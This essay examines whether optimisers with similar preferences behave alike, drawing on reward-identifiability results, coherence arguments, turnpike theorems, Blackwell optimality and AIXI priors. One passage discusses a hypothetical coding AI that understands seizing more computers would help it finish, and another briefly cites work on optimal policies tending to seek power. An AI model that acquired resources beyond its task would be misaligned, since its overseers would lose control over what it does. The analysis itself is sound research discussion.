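Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people will come to agree about what makes the future good, draws a related distinction. Alice may want to help the poor and also happen to believe that this is the best thing to do, or she may want to do whatever is best and help the poor because she believes that is best. She acts the same way today in both cases, but if she learned that something else was better, she would change course only in the second.

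### What behaviour leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a system's preferences from its actions. It usually represents preferences with a *reward function*, which assigns points to each step. The system's utility is the total, often with later points counting for less. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes reward functions that give the same points for everything, because they make every policy equally good.

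Excluding constant rewards still leaves many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what an observer still wouldn't know with unlimited data. Suppose the observer knows every action that is optimal in every state. The observer can build a reward function that fits by choosing any number as the value of each state, then setting rewards so that the optimal actions deliver exactly that value and all other actions deliver less, by any amount. For example, a robot that stays at the fast tap might rank the slow tap second, or might rank it below a dry tile, and an observer couldn't tell which until the fast tap ran dry.

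Skalse and colleagues prove an even stronger result about a change of surroundings. For every action whose results differ between the old and new surroundings, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average reward in the new ones. For example, two robots might move in a world where wind blows any robot that steps east onto a northern or a southern tile with equal chance. One robot gets five points on either tile. The other gets 100 points on the northern tile and loses 90 on the southern one, which also averages five. The robots agree on the value of every plan, so they make the same choices. If the wind then settles so that the step always ends on the southern tile, the first robot still gets five points but the second loses 90. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on where an action leads, as they do in this example.

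Two reward functions can also look different but express the same preferences. Suppose a robot runs forever, and a point received one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. A programmer adds nine points whenever the robot enters a certain tile and subtracts ten on the next step. When the robot enters the tile, the later loss of ten counts as nine, so the two changes cancel and no path's total changes. If the robot starts on that tile, every path loses the same ten points, so its choices still don't change. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore compare the totals for whole courses of action rather than the points for single steps.

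In practice an observer knows even less than these results assume. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that people who study human experts usually have only a sample of the experts' behaviour, not their whole policy. A sample from a system that behaves optimally covers only the states the system chooses to visit. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in the other states could be almost anything, as long as they don't make a detour worthwhile. For the same reason, trained networks that match on every test can differ on untested inputs.

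Outside pressure can hide differences too. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which had endorsed polygamy on religious grounds. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the church's president announced that he had received a revelation against it. Someone who compared only later marriages might have concluded that Mormons and other Americans had always wanted the same thing. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so the pressure seems eventually to have changed their preferences as well as their behaviour.

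Some observations reveal more about preferences than others. Choices between gambles show how strongly a system prefers one outcome to another, which rankings of sure outcomes don't. Mistakes can also show the strength of a preference. Under one common model of error, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 88% of the time if it is better by two. A perfect chooser picks the better option every time in both cases, so its choices don't show the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons of this kind can reveal more than perfect ones, but only if the observer knows exactly how the errors arise. They also suggest watching a system in several different environments.

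### Preferences or poor planning

To infer a system's preferences from its behaviour, an observer also has to know how well the system pursues them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the case where this is unknown. They divide a system into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the system's biases and mistakes. They prove that any policy fits any reward function, given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

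A robot that walks to the fast tap and stays there fits at least four descriptions:

| What it values | How it chooses | Where it goes if someone moves the tap |
|---|---|---|
| More water | Picks the best plan | The tap's new place |
| Less water | Picks the worst plan | The tap's new place |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed route | The tap's old place |
| Each step of its usual route | Picks the step with the most points now | The tap's old place |

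Moving the tap separates the top two rows from the bottom two. But if the robot follows the tap, an observer can rewrite the bottom rows to fit, using either a fixed list that covers both tap positions or points for each step of both routes. The observer can do the same after any further experiment. No experiment can separate the top two rows, because reversing both the preferences and the planner never changes the behaviour.

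Choosing the simplest description does not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second row needs only two more minus signs than the first, so it is about as simple. Descriptions like those in the bottom two rows are close to the shortest possible for any policy, because they need little beyond the policy itself.

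A realistic description of a human is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences and biases would have to include the strength of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument but don't prove it, and any measure of program length depends on the programming language. The problem of the reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture.

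This could matter a lot in practice, because if an assistant has no idea which reward function is right, then for any policy it adopts there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't supply these. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

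The definition of an optimiser contains one such assumption, that its preferences are the ordering along which it reliably moves its surroundings upwards. Under this assumption, a robot that fills its tank prefers more water, and the second row is only an odd way of describing the first. This fixes the direction of the robot's preferences but doesn't separate them from its power. A robot that stays at the slow tap may prefer that tap's water, or it may be unable to plan four steps ahead. An observer who sees two robots at different taps can't tell whether their preferences or their powers differ.

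Looking inside an optimiser helps when it is possible. A hand-written planner may store its utility function in a readable file. The network and the heap have no such file, so an observer has to infer their preferences from their behaviour, which raises all the difficulties above.

### A difference of one per cent

Suppose the check shows that two optimisers have almost the same utility function. Each has $100 to divide between two goods, x and y, which both cost $1 per unit. The first optimiser values each unit of x at 1.01 and each unit of y at 1, while the second values each unit of x at 1 and each unit of y at 1.01.

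The first buys (100, 0), which means 100 units of x and none of y, and the second buys (0, 100). Their purchases don't overlap, yet each would score almost as well with the other's. The first gets 101 points from its own purchase and would get 100 from the second's, a loss of just under 1%.

The result changes if each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the amount, the first optimiser maximises 1.01√x + √y. It does best when the last unit of money spent on each good adds the same value, which happens when x is 1.01² times y. It buys about (50.5, 49.5), and the second buys about (49.5, 50.5). Each would lose only about 0.005% of its value by making the other's choice.

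The change from one case to the other is gradual:

| Value of an amount x | First optimiser buys | Second optimiser buys |
|---|---|---|
| x | (100, 0) | (0, 100) |
| x to the power 0.99 | (73, 27) | (27, 73) |
| x to the power 0.9 | (52.5, 47.5) | (47.5, 52.5) |
| Square root of x | (50.5, 49.5) | (49.5, 50.5) |

The optimisers disagree about values by one per cent in every row, but the gap between their choices depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. In the bottom row, nearly equal preferences are enough to produce similar outcomes. In the top row, the preferences have to be exactly equal, or at least favour the same good.

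Forethought argues that similar values favour increasingly different outcomes as optimisation power grows. The essay compares the view that a life is good if it contains a lot of pleasure with the view that it is good if the person's wishes come true. Curing diseases is good on both views, because illness reduces pleasure and disrupts most people's plans. Once there are no more diseases to cure, the two views favour different things. A life with the most pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any wishes.

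A budget can also represent this argument. Suppose two optimisers both value health at ten points a unit, and there is no more health to buy after the first 100 units. One spends the rest of its budget on pleasure and the other on fulfilled wishes, each worth one point a unit to the optimiser that buys it and nothing to the other. With a budget of 100, they do the same thing. With 1,000, they spend 900 units differently, and each would lose 47% of its value under the other's plan. With 10,000, the loss is 91%.

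Forethought's conclusion follows here because the shared good runs out and each side places no value on the other's favourite good. Neither condition holds in general. In the square-root example, the two optimisers divide their money in the same proportions whatever the budget. In the example with constant values, the gap between their purchases grows with the budget, but the loss stays under 1%. To judge a real pair, we need to know both how far apart their outcomes would be and how much each would lose under the other's outcome.

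The essay also illustrates this worry with two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. The image is about moral reflection, during which people's values themselves change. It gives a reason to doubt that two systems with the same preferences today will still have the same ones later, which is a separate question from what a small fixed difference leads to over time.

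### Whether a system has one set of preferences

Everything so far has assumed that each system has a utility function. According to the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this is true exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
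- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that may yield X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

*Coherence arguments* are meant to show that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it were maximising a utility function. Someone might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pay a penny for each swap to a fruit they prefer. After three swaps, they would have their original fruit back and be three pence poorer. The reasoning is that capable systems will avoid preferences that lead to such losses.

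Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this conclusion rules out no behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever a system does, it could have a utility function that ranks exactly that history above all others. A robot that twitches forever is a perfect maximiser if its utility is the number of twitches. Shah concluded that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour.

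His objection also affects the comparison of optimisers. If utility functions can rank whole histories, including each step of the route, then having the same preferences can amount to having the same policy, and it is trivially true that optimisers with the same preferences behave alike. The claim is informative only if the preferences rank something coarser than the full history, such as the litres in the tank.

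In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, but argues only that coherence arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Other defenders of the connection argue that developers mostly reward systems for results, so a system that values going round in circles for its own sake will score badly and training will change it.

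This last reply is convincing for systems that people train for results. But it relies on a fact about training that isn't part of the theorem, and Shah had never denied that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. The reply also doesn't apply to the heap, which nobody trained.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He reviews the theorems cited in AI safety writing and finds none that proves a system without a utility function is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the system cares about and better in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't mention such strategies. He concentrates on completeness, because a system can have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them.

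Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a *preferential gap* by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose one of them if a dollar is added to it. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar comes with the egg.

Thornley argues that a system with gaps can avoid being exploited if it never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Under the rule, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up the egg with the dollar. He shows that a system that knows what offers are coming and can plan ahead will never have to act against its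 preferences to follow the rule, provided its strict preferences are transitive.

One commenter on Thornley's essay wanted a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of establishing the same conclusion. Another asked for a realistic example of a highly capable and useful system that has gaps in its preferences and doesn't behave foolishly. The request is fair, but Thornley's rule does show that avoiding exploitation is not by itself a reason to expect complete preferences.

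Gaps matter for the claim because they leave more room for differences than ties do. Adding a dollar to one option makes two indifferent optimisers choose alike, but two optimisers with the same gap may still choose differently. Thornley's rule also makes later choices depend on earlier ones, so two systems with identical preferences can behave differently because of their histories. A system that has turned down the egg with the dollar must refuse the plain egg, while one that never had such an offer may accept it.

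People don't clearly have one coherent set of preferences either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people described their values differently when the order of the questions changed. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point about AI in January 2026. He criticised the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and wrote that Anthropic's researchers had found them to be far more psychologically complex. Some critics replied that this describes present systems, and that a system powerful enough to do very difficult things would have to pursue goals more single-mindedly. Others defended him with the example of a program that writes software. It might understand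 that seizing more computers would improve its chance of finishing, and still just write the code, because that is what it was trained to do.

Amodei can observe such systems closely, so his remark is good evidence against a single narrow goal, though he also has a commercial interest in how people see them. It is weaker evidence against a single utility function, because a person who cares about family, work and music can have one consistent ordering in which all three count. The check fails only if the ordering changes, for instance if a model reverses its ranking of two outcomes when it switches from playing a teacher to playing a salesman. Two models might then have the same preferences in one role but not in another, so anyone comparing them has to specify the role.

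### One machine, several goals

Even a machine with an explicit utility function has other goals at other levels of description. The robot's program maximises litres, a controller in its wheels keeps their speed constant, and a circuit keeps the voltage at five volts. Each of these corrects for disturbances, so each is an optimiser with its own preferences. Another robot might have the same program but legs instead of wheels. The two robots have the same preferences as whole machines, although only the first has a part that regulates wheel speed.

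Some writers conclude that there is no fact about what a physical system wants, only a choice of how to describe it. They point out that inferring a person's values requires first deciding which atoms belong to the person and what to do if the person says different things on different days. The reply is that a description can be precise even when others are possible. "The utility function that the programmer wrote" refers to one definite thing, even though it doesn't appear in the circuit diagram.

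This reply works well for the planner, whose programmer chose a level of description. It works less well for the network, because its developers chose how to score it in training but not what it would come to value. The heap has no author whose intention could settle the question. If it steers the water in the room towards the tank and also keeps its own temperature steady, an observer can call either its goal. The planner might share one of these goals and not the other, so anyone who says the planner and the heap have the same preferences has to name the level of description first.

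## Checking whether a longer horizon leaves fewer good plans

Suppose two optimisers have passed the check on preferences, both know exactly how their world works, and no other agents are around to reward or punish them later. In some worlds, a long horizon makes the two more alike, because mistakes have more time to add up. In others it leaves more room for differences, and in a few it lets even identical planners diverge permanently.

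### One best value, several best plans

There is only one best achievable value, but several different plans may achieve it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the optimal value as a maximum over all policies, but works with a set of optimal policies. In the worlds it studies, which have finitely many states and actions, this set has at least one member and may have many.

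The robot's six shortest routes to the fast tap tie at 21 litres over ten steps only because dry tiles yield nothing. If every tile leaked a few drops per visit, and the amount varied from tile to tile, the six routes would cross different tiles, so their totals could agree only by coincidence and one route would be best. Exact ties are rare in the sense that almost any small change in what the optimiser values will break them. They persist when its preferences don't depend on whatever distinguishes the plans.

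Breaking the tie makes little practical difference, however. The best route beats the other five by a few drops in 21 litres, and a robot that is even slightly inaccurate may take any of the six. Near-ties like this are common because each extra step multiplies the number of plans but adds only a few litres to the range of possible totals. With five possible moves per step, there are 9,765,625 ten-step plans. If dry tiles yield nothing, every plan's total is a whole number of litres from 0 to 21, so more than 440,000 plans must share at least one of those totals. Most of the plans are poor, but 168 of them collect 18 litres, the next highest total after the 21 litres that six plans collect.

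### A thousand steps with ten to spare

An optimiser that gets one point for every step it works and none for a step it wastes can score at most 1,000 points over 1,000 steps. It needs only 990 to be within 1% of that total, so it can waste any ten steps, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten.

| Horizon | Steps it can waste | Ways to choose them | Share of all schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
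| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1 in 4 × 10²⁷⁷ |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. With a longer horizon, there are far more good schedules, but they make up a far smaller share of all schedules. This is possible because, as with the panel of switches, a target can be a tiny fraction of the options and still contain many of them. An optimiser therefore needs more bits of power to find a good schedule, but an observer who knows that it has found one is less able to say which.

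These members are fairly similar, though. Two optimisers that choose their ten wasted steps at random both work nearly all the time, so their strategies are alike and their actions will match in about 980 of the 1,000 steps. The observer can't predict when the exceptions will come or what the optimiser will do in them. One per cent of a year is more than three and a half days, which may be enough time to do something that matters a great deal to somebody else.

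The result also depends on whether the margin is a fixed number of points or a percentage. If an optimiser may fall short by ten points whatever the horizon, it can waste ten steps out of 1,000 or ten out of a million. Two such optimisers differ in at most 20 steps, so the share of steps in which they differ shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. A percentage margin lets the number of differences grow with the horizon, so anyone who says that two systems are "both close to optimal" should say which kind of margin they mean.

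### Doors that lock

Irreversible choices can narrow the options instead. Suppose the robot stands before two doors that will lock behind it. A tap just inside the left door gives two litres a step from the first step. If the robot takes the right door, it walks ten steps without collecting anything before reaching a tap that gives three litres a step. Over H steps, the left door yields 2H litres and the right door 3(H − 10).

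With a horizon of 30 steps, both doors yield 60 litres, so two robots may well choose differently. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the left door yields 2,000 litres and the right door yields 2,970. Choosing left gives up about a third of the best total, so every robot that gets within 1% of that total will go right. The long horizon has made the robots choose the same action, which is a stronger result than having similar strategies.

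The lock is essential because, if the doors stayed open, a robot could step through the left one, turn round and go through the right one instead. It would lose two steps, or at most six litres out of 2,970, and would still be well within the margin.

Turner and colleagues have a theorem about this that sets the horizon in another way, with a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of each further step. At 0.95, a litre ten steps from now counts for 0.6 litres today, and all future steps together have 20 times the weight of the first. The closer the discount factor is to 1, the longer the horizon. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step, the average rewards per step that an optimiser can achieve from them differ by at most the range of rewards times one minus the discount factor. With rewards between zero and three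 litres, the difference is at most 1.5 litres per step at a discount factor of 0.5, but only 0.03 at 0.99. They state this for an average over many goals, and it also covers a single goal. A reversible step therefore matters less to an optimiser as its horizon grows, but an irreversible step can matter as much as before.

Locked doors don't always make optimisers with the same preferences agree. A longer horizon increases the loss from choosing the worse room, but when neither room is worse, it gives them no reason to choose the same one.

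### The turnpike theorem

The best general argument that long horizons make plans alike is the turnpike argument from economics. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, trace the name to a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow about how an economy should build up capital. The three economists compared the problem to driving through a network of minor roads with a fast toll road, or turnpike, alongside. The driver may never use the turnpike on a short trip, but if the start and destination are far enough apart, "it will always pay to get on to the ...", even if this adds a few miles at either end.

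In economic models, the turnpike is typically a state that gives the highest utility per period of all those the planner can maintain indefinitely. In one version of the theorem, for any distance ε there is a number N, independent of the horizon, such that the best plan spends at most N periods farther than ε from the turnpike. If N is 50, the theorem guarantees little about the best plan for 60 periods, but the best plan for a million periods must stay within ε of the turnpike for all but at most 50 of them.

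The simplest versions need four conditions:

- If two one-period changes are possible, so is the average of the two, and it gives more than the average of their utilities. This excludes increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output.
- Stocks of capital can't grow without limit.
- The planner can get from the starting stock to the turnpike, and from there to any required final stock, in a number of periods that does not depend on the horizon.
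- Later periods count as much as earlier ones, or nearly as much.

The proof works by adding up small losses. Under these conditions there is a price p for capital such that no period can beat the turnpike, once the change in the stock is valued at that price. If u is the utility of a period that starts with capital k and ends with k′, and u* is the utility of a period on the turnpike, then

u + p(k′ − k) ≤ u*

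The two sides are equal on the turnpike, and in any period farther than ε from it the left side is smaller by at least some fixed amount δ. Over a plan of T periods, the changes in the stock add up to the difference between the final and the initial stock. A plan that spends n periods away from the turnpike can therefore get at most

T × u* + p × (initial stock − final stock) − n × δ

A simple alternative is to go to the turnpike, stay there and leave only at the end if necessary. That plan gets T × u* minus a fixed loss for getting on and off. The best plan must do at least as well, so n × δ can't exceed that loss plus the value of the difference in stocks. Neither amount grows with the horizon. If their sum never exceeds 5 points and δ is 0.1, the best plan spends at most 50 periods away from the turnpike.

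McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, used this *value loss* method for an economy whose technology and tastes may change over time. His proofs don't require a best steady state. Without one, the best plans approach one another rather than a fixed point, which is closer to what we need to support the claim about optimisers. He also extended the theorems to a classical model in which a set of one-period changes tie for the highest value. There the method shows only that good plans stay near that set, so two planners may be in different parts of it.

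The argument also covers imperfect planners. In the example above, a plan that falls m points short of the best can spend at most (5 + m)/0.1 periods away from the turnpike, so a shortfall of one point raises the limit from 50 periods to 60. But if a period on the turnpike is worth one point and the planner may fall short by 1% over 10,000 periods, m is about 100 and the limit rises to about 1,050 periods, or about a tenth of the plan. The wasted steps are a special case in which each period off the turnpike loses a full point.

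On this evidence, two differently built planners share a strategy. If each is within ε of the turnpike in all but N periods, they are within 2ε of each other in all but 2N periods, even if they started far apart. The theorem does not imply that they take the same action in any given period or approach the turnpike in the same way.

Engineers have a sharper version. Trélat and Zuazua prove it for systems whose motion is linear and whose costs grow with the square of the distance from a target, provided the controls can steer the system from any state to any other. The gap between the best plan and the turnpike at time t is then at most a constant multiple of

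e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t))

where T is the horizon and ν is a positive rate that depends on the system but not on the horizon. The first term fades after the start and the second grows towards the end. With ν = 0.5, the first term is below 0.01 after ten units of time.

A crude plan therefore does almost as well as the best one. It steers to the turnpike quickly, stays there, and steers to the final state at the last moment. Spacecraft often move between orbits in the same pattern, with a short engine burn, a long coast and another short burn. For a car that can't turn sharply, the shortest path between two distant points also follows this pattern, with a curve, a long straight line and another curve.

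### A growth model in numbers

A standard model illustrates the convergence. An economy produces k^0.3 units of output from k units of capital, and the old capital is used up. A planner divides the output between consumption and savings, which become the next period's capital. Each period's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the discount factor is 0.95.

To find the best rate of saving, consider one extra unit saved today. It costs 1/c in utility, where c is today's consumption. It adds 0.3 × y′/k′ units to the next period's output, where y′ is that output and k′ is the capital that produced it. Each of those units is worth 1/c′ in utility, multiplied by 0.95 for the delay. On the best plan the cost equals the gain:

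1/c = 0.95 × 0.3 × y′/(k′ × c′)

If the planner always saves the same fraction s of its output y, then c = (1 − s)y, k′ = sy and c′ = (1 − s)y′. Substituting these and cancelling gives s = 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285, so the best plan saves 28.5% of output in every period, however rich or poor the economy is. Capital stops changing when k = 0.285 × k^0.3, which is at about k = 0.166.

Two planners start with very different amounts of capital and follow this plan:

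| Period | Capital, poor start | Capital, rich start | Lead of the rich economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 9,900% |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.285 | 298% |
| 2 | 0.129 | 0.196 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.169 | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.167 | 1.1% |

Each period, the logarithm of the ratio between the two stocks shrinks to 0.3 times its previous value. After ten periods, the economies differ by less than 0.003%.

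A finite horizon changes only the end of the plan. If capital has no value to the planner after the last period, the planner saves nothing in that period. Counting back from there, it saves 22.2%, 26.8%, 28.0% and 28.4%, and with five periods to go it is back at 28.5% to one decimal place. Two planners with horizons of 50 and 500 periods therefore behave almost identically for the first 45. Cass (1966) proved a turnpike theorem for a more general growth model with a finite planning period in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes the same pattern for such models, in which the best finite plan looks more like the infinite one the farther away its end is.

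The model also has only one best plan from each starting point, because each extra unit of consumption adds less utility and each extra unit of capital adds less output. Two perfect planners with the same capital will therefore take the same action in every period, however they are built. This is the strongest form of the claim that optimisers with the same preferences behave alike.

Imperfect planners have much more freedom. Suppose one always saves 24% of output and another always saves 34%. Each loses less than 1%, measured as the cut in every period's consumption that would make the best plan only as good as the planner's own. Yet the first economy settles at a capital stock of 0.130 and the second at 0.214, which is 64% higher. Both follow turnpike-like paths, but the two paths are not close to each other. The flat top that was a problem for the small-target argument also appears in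 this model, which economists use as a textbook case of convergence.

### Two long-run destinations

The first condition of the turnpike theorem, which excludes increasing returns, often fails in real life. Half a bridge is useless, and a very small steelworks may never be profitable. *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (Skiba, 1978) analyses an economy in which each extra unit of capital at first adds more output than the one before, and later adds less. A planner in such an economy may face a threshold, which *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model* (Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura, 2019) describes as a level of capital below which the best path leads to a lower steady state and above which it leads to a higher one.

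For example, suppose someone owns a workshop that yields one unit of goods a year and a half-built factory that will yield three. To finish the factory, the owner must put the workshop's entire output into it for n more years. The unfinished factory has no other use, and once finished it replaces the workshop. The owner wants to consume as many goods as possible, with a discount factor of 0.95.

Keeping the workshop is worth 20 units, and finishing the factory is worth 60 × 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of years of work remaining. With 21 years left, the factory is worth 20.4 units and the owner should build it, but with 22 years left it is worth 19.4 and the owner should not. So if two owners with identical preferences and unlimited power inherit factories 21 and 22 years from completion, the first will end up with three units a year and the second with one. The gap between them grows, whereas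 in the growth model it would have closed.

These two owners differ in their starting points, whereas the original claim was about optimisers that differ in design. But design can also matter near a threshold. With 21 years to go, an owner who keeps the workshop loses only 2.1% of the achievable value. With 22 years to go, an owner who builds loses 2.9%. A small imperfection in planning can therefore lead to a very different outcome, and when two plans are exactly tied, even perfect planners may choose differently. Their strategies and outcomes then differ, and only the values they achieve remain similar.

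A more patient owner should be willing to build with more work remaining. At a discount factor of 0.99, the owner should build even if 109 years of work remain, and for any given n there is a discount factor above which building is better. So in this example, a long enough horizon does restore agreement.

A longer horizon doesn't always have this effect, because the two destinations may be equally good. Trélat and Zuazua give an example with a single state, where the penalty grows as the state moves away from 1 and as the controls push harder. They adjusted the system so that two resting points, at about 0.059 and 1.961, have the same penalty per unit of time. They then computed the best plans from various starting points to a final state of 1. Plans that started below a threshold between 1.16 and 1.17 spent their middle stretch near the first resting point, and those that started above it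 spent theirs near the second. Because the penalties are equal, staying longer at either point doesn't make it better than the other.

Having a single best resting point does not guarantee that optimisers will agree either. In another of their examples, an object moves in a plane and has exactly one resting point with the lowest running cost. It can also circle farther out without any push, at zero running cost. Over 100 units of time, the best plan that stays near the resting point has a total cost of about 52.4, compared with about 45.7 for the plan that spends most of its time near the circle. An optimiser that improves its plan only by small changes could settle for the first plan, while one that searches more widely would find the second.

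Two optimisers that both find the circle can follow the same strategy and still be on opposite sides of it at a given moment, because every position on the circle is equally good. Changing position causes a one-time loss that does not grow with the horizon.

### Impatience and chaos

Strong discounting undermines the proof of the turnpike theorem in a different way. The proof requires the losses from staying away from the turnpike to add up until they exceed the loss from moving to it. If later periods count for little, the total may never get that large.

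In *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986) take any rule that gives the next period's capital as a twice-differentiable function of today's and construct a growth problem in which following that rule is the best policy, provided the discount factor is small enough. So assuming that a planner optimises does not by itself exclude any such rule, including chaotic ones.

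One chaotic rule turns x into 4x(1 − x) each period. Two economies that follow it from almost the same starting point, 0.300 and 0.301, soon diverge and are at 0.04 and 0.62 after ten periods. Following this rule is optimal for a sufficiently impatient planner with the right technology and tastes. The patient planners in the growth model, by contrast, converged from starting points a hundredfold apart.

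In each of the constructed problems, the rule gives one definite next step for every level of capital, so two perfect planners that start with exactly the same capital and follow the rule exactly will have the same chaotic path forever. But the rule magnifies even the smallest difference between them, such as a rounding error in the third decimal place. The result therefore leaves intact the claim that equal optimisers behave alike in single actions taken from the same state, but the claim no longer holds for long-run paths once the planners are slightly imperfect. The result also requires short horizons in the relevant sense, so it does not refute a claim about patient optimisers.

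### When more patience stops making a difference

Two optimisers with different discount factors have different preferences, so the claim does not strictly cover them, but they may still behave alike. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, cite a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about worlds with finitely many states and actions. In any such world, there is a policy that is best for every discount factor close enough to 1, and it always takes the same action in the same state. Such a policy is now called *Blackwell-optimal*.

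Let g be the discount factor of the robot with two taps and an endless future. The slow tap gives one litre from the first step on, which is worth 1/(1 − g). The fast tap gives three litres from the fourth step on, which is worth 3g³/(1 − g). The fast tap is better when g³ is greater than one third, which means g is above about 0.693. Robots with discount factors of 0.7 and 0.999 value the future very differently, but both should walk to the fast tap and stay there.

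*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduces the term *Blackwell discount factor* for such a threshold, and shows that every policy that is optimal for a discount factor above it is also Blackwell-optimal. This result covers whole policies, so it applies to the action taken in every state. But it does not make the best policy unique. All six shortest routes to the fast tap remain tied at every discount factor, so two patient robots may still take different ones.

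The threshold can also be very close to 1. If the fast tap were 100 steps away, the robot would need a discount factor above 0.989 to prefer it. An observer can't tell whether two "patient" systems are both above the threshold without knowing how far away the best opportunities in their world are.

Caring only about the average reward per step over an endless future leaves even more plans tied. A robot that idles for a million steps and then goes to the fast tap still averages three litres per step in the long run, the same as one that goes there at once. Any finite stretch of behaviour is therefore compatible with the best possible average, as long as the robot can still get to the tap afterwards. A Blackwell-optimal robot never idles like this, because at every discount factor below 1 the delay reduces its discounted total of water.

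Blackwell's theorem depends on the world being finite. In the growth model, capital and saving can take any value in a continuous range. The best saving rate is 0.3 times the discount factor, so it is 28.5% at a discount factor of 0.95, 29.7% at 0.99 and 29.97% at 0.999. Planners with different discount factors therefore never share a best policy, however patient they are. But their saving rates approach 30% as they become more patient, so very patient planners act nearly alike in every period.

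## Checking whether different beliefs wear off

The planners in the last section knew exactly how their world works, but most optimisers have to find out. They may begin with different *priors*, which are the probabilities they give to possible worlds before they observe anything. Two perfect planners with the same preferences can keep different beliefs for ever and act on them at every step. If experience does correct a mistaken prior, the prior affects only early behaviour, and a long horizon leaves more time for the correction.

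### An ideal agent with a dogma

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives some weight to every world that a computer program could run, usually more to worlds with shorter programs. After each observation, AIXI shifts weight towards the worlds in which it was most likely. It always takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. No real computer could run AIXI, and the model leaves the agent's own hardware out of the world. But AIXI never makes a mistake in planning, so apart from ties, any difference between two AIXIs with the same rewards and discounting must come from their priors.

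The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many priors of this kind. The choice makes little difference to an agent that only predicts. If a program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong guesses has an upper limit, and changing the language changes that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that agents that act have no such protection. They construct a *dogmatic prior* in four steps:

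1. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "walk to the slow tap and stay there".
2. Take an ordinary prior over all computable worlds.
3. Add a punishing world. It behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but from the first departure onwards it gives zero reward for ever.
4. Give the punishing world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number.

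With ε = 0.01, the punishing world gets 99.01% of the weight and the ordinary prior gets 0.99%. The agent has still not ruled out any computable world.

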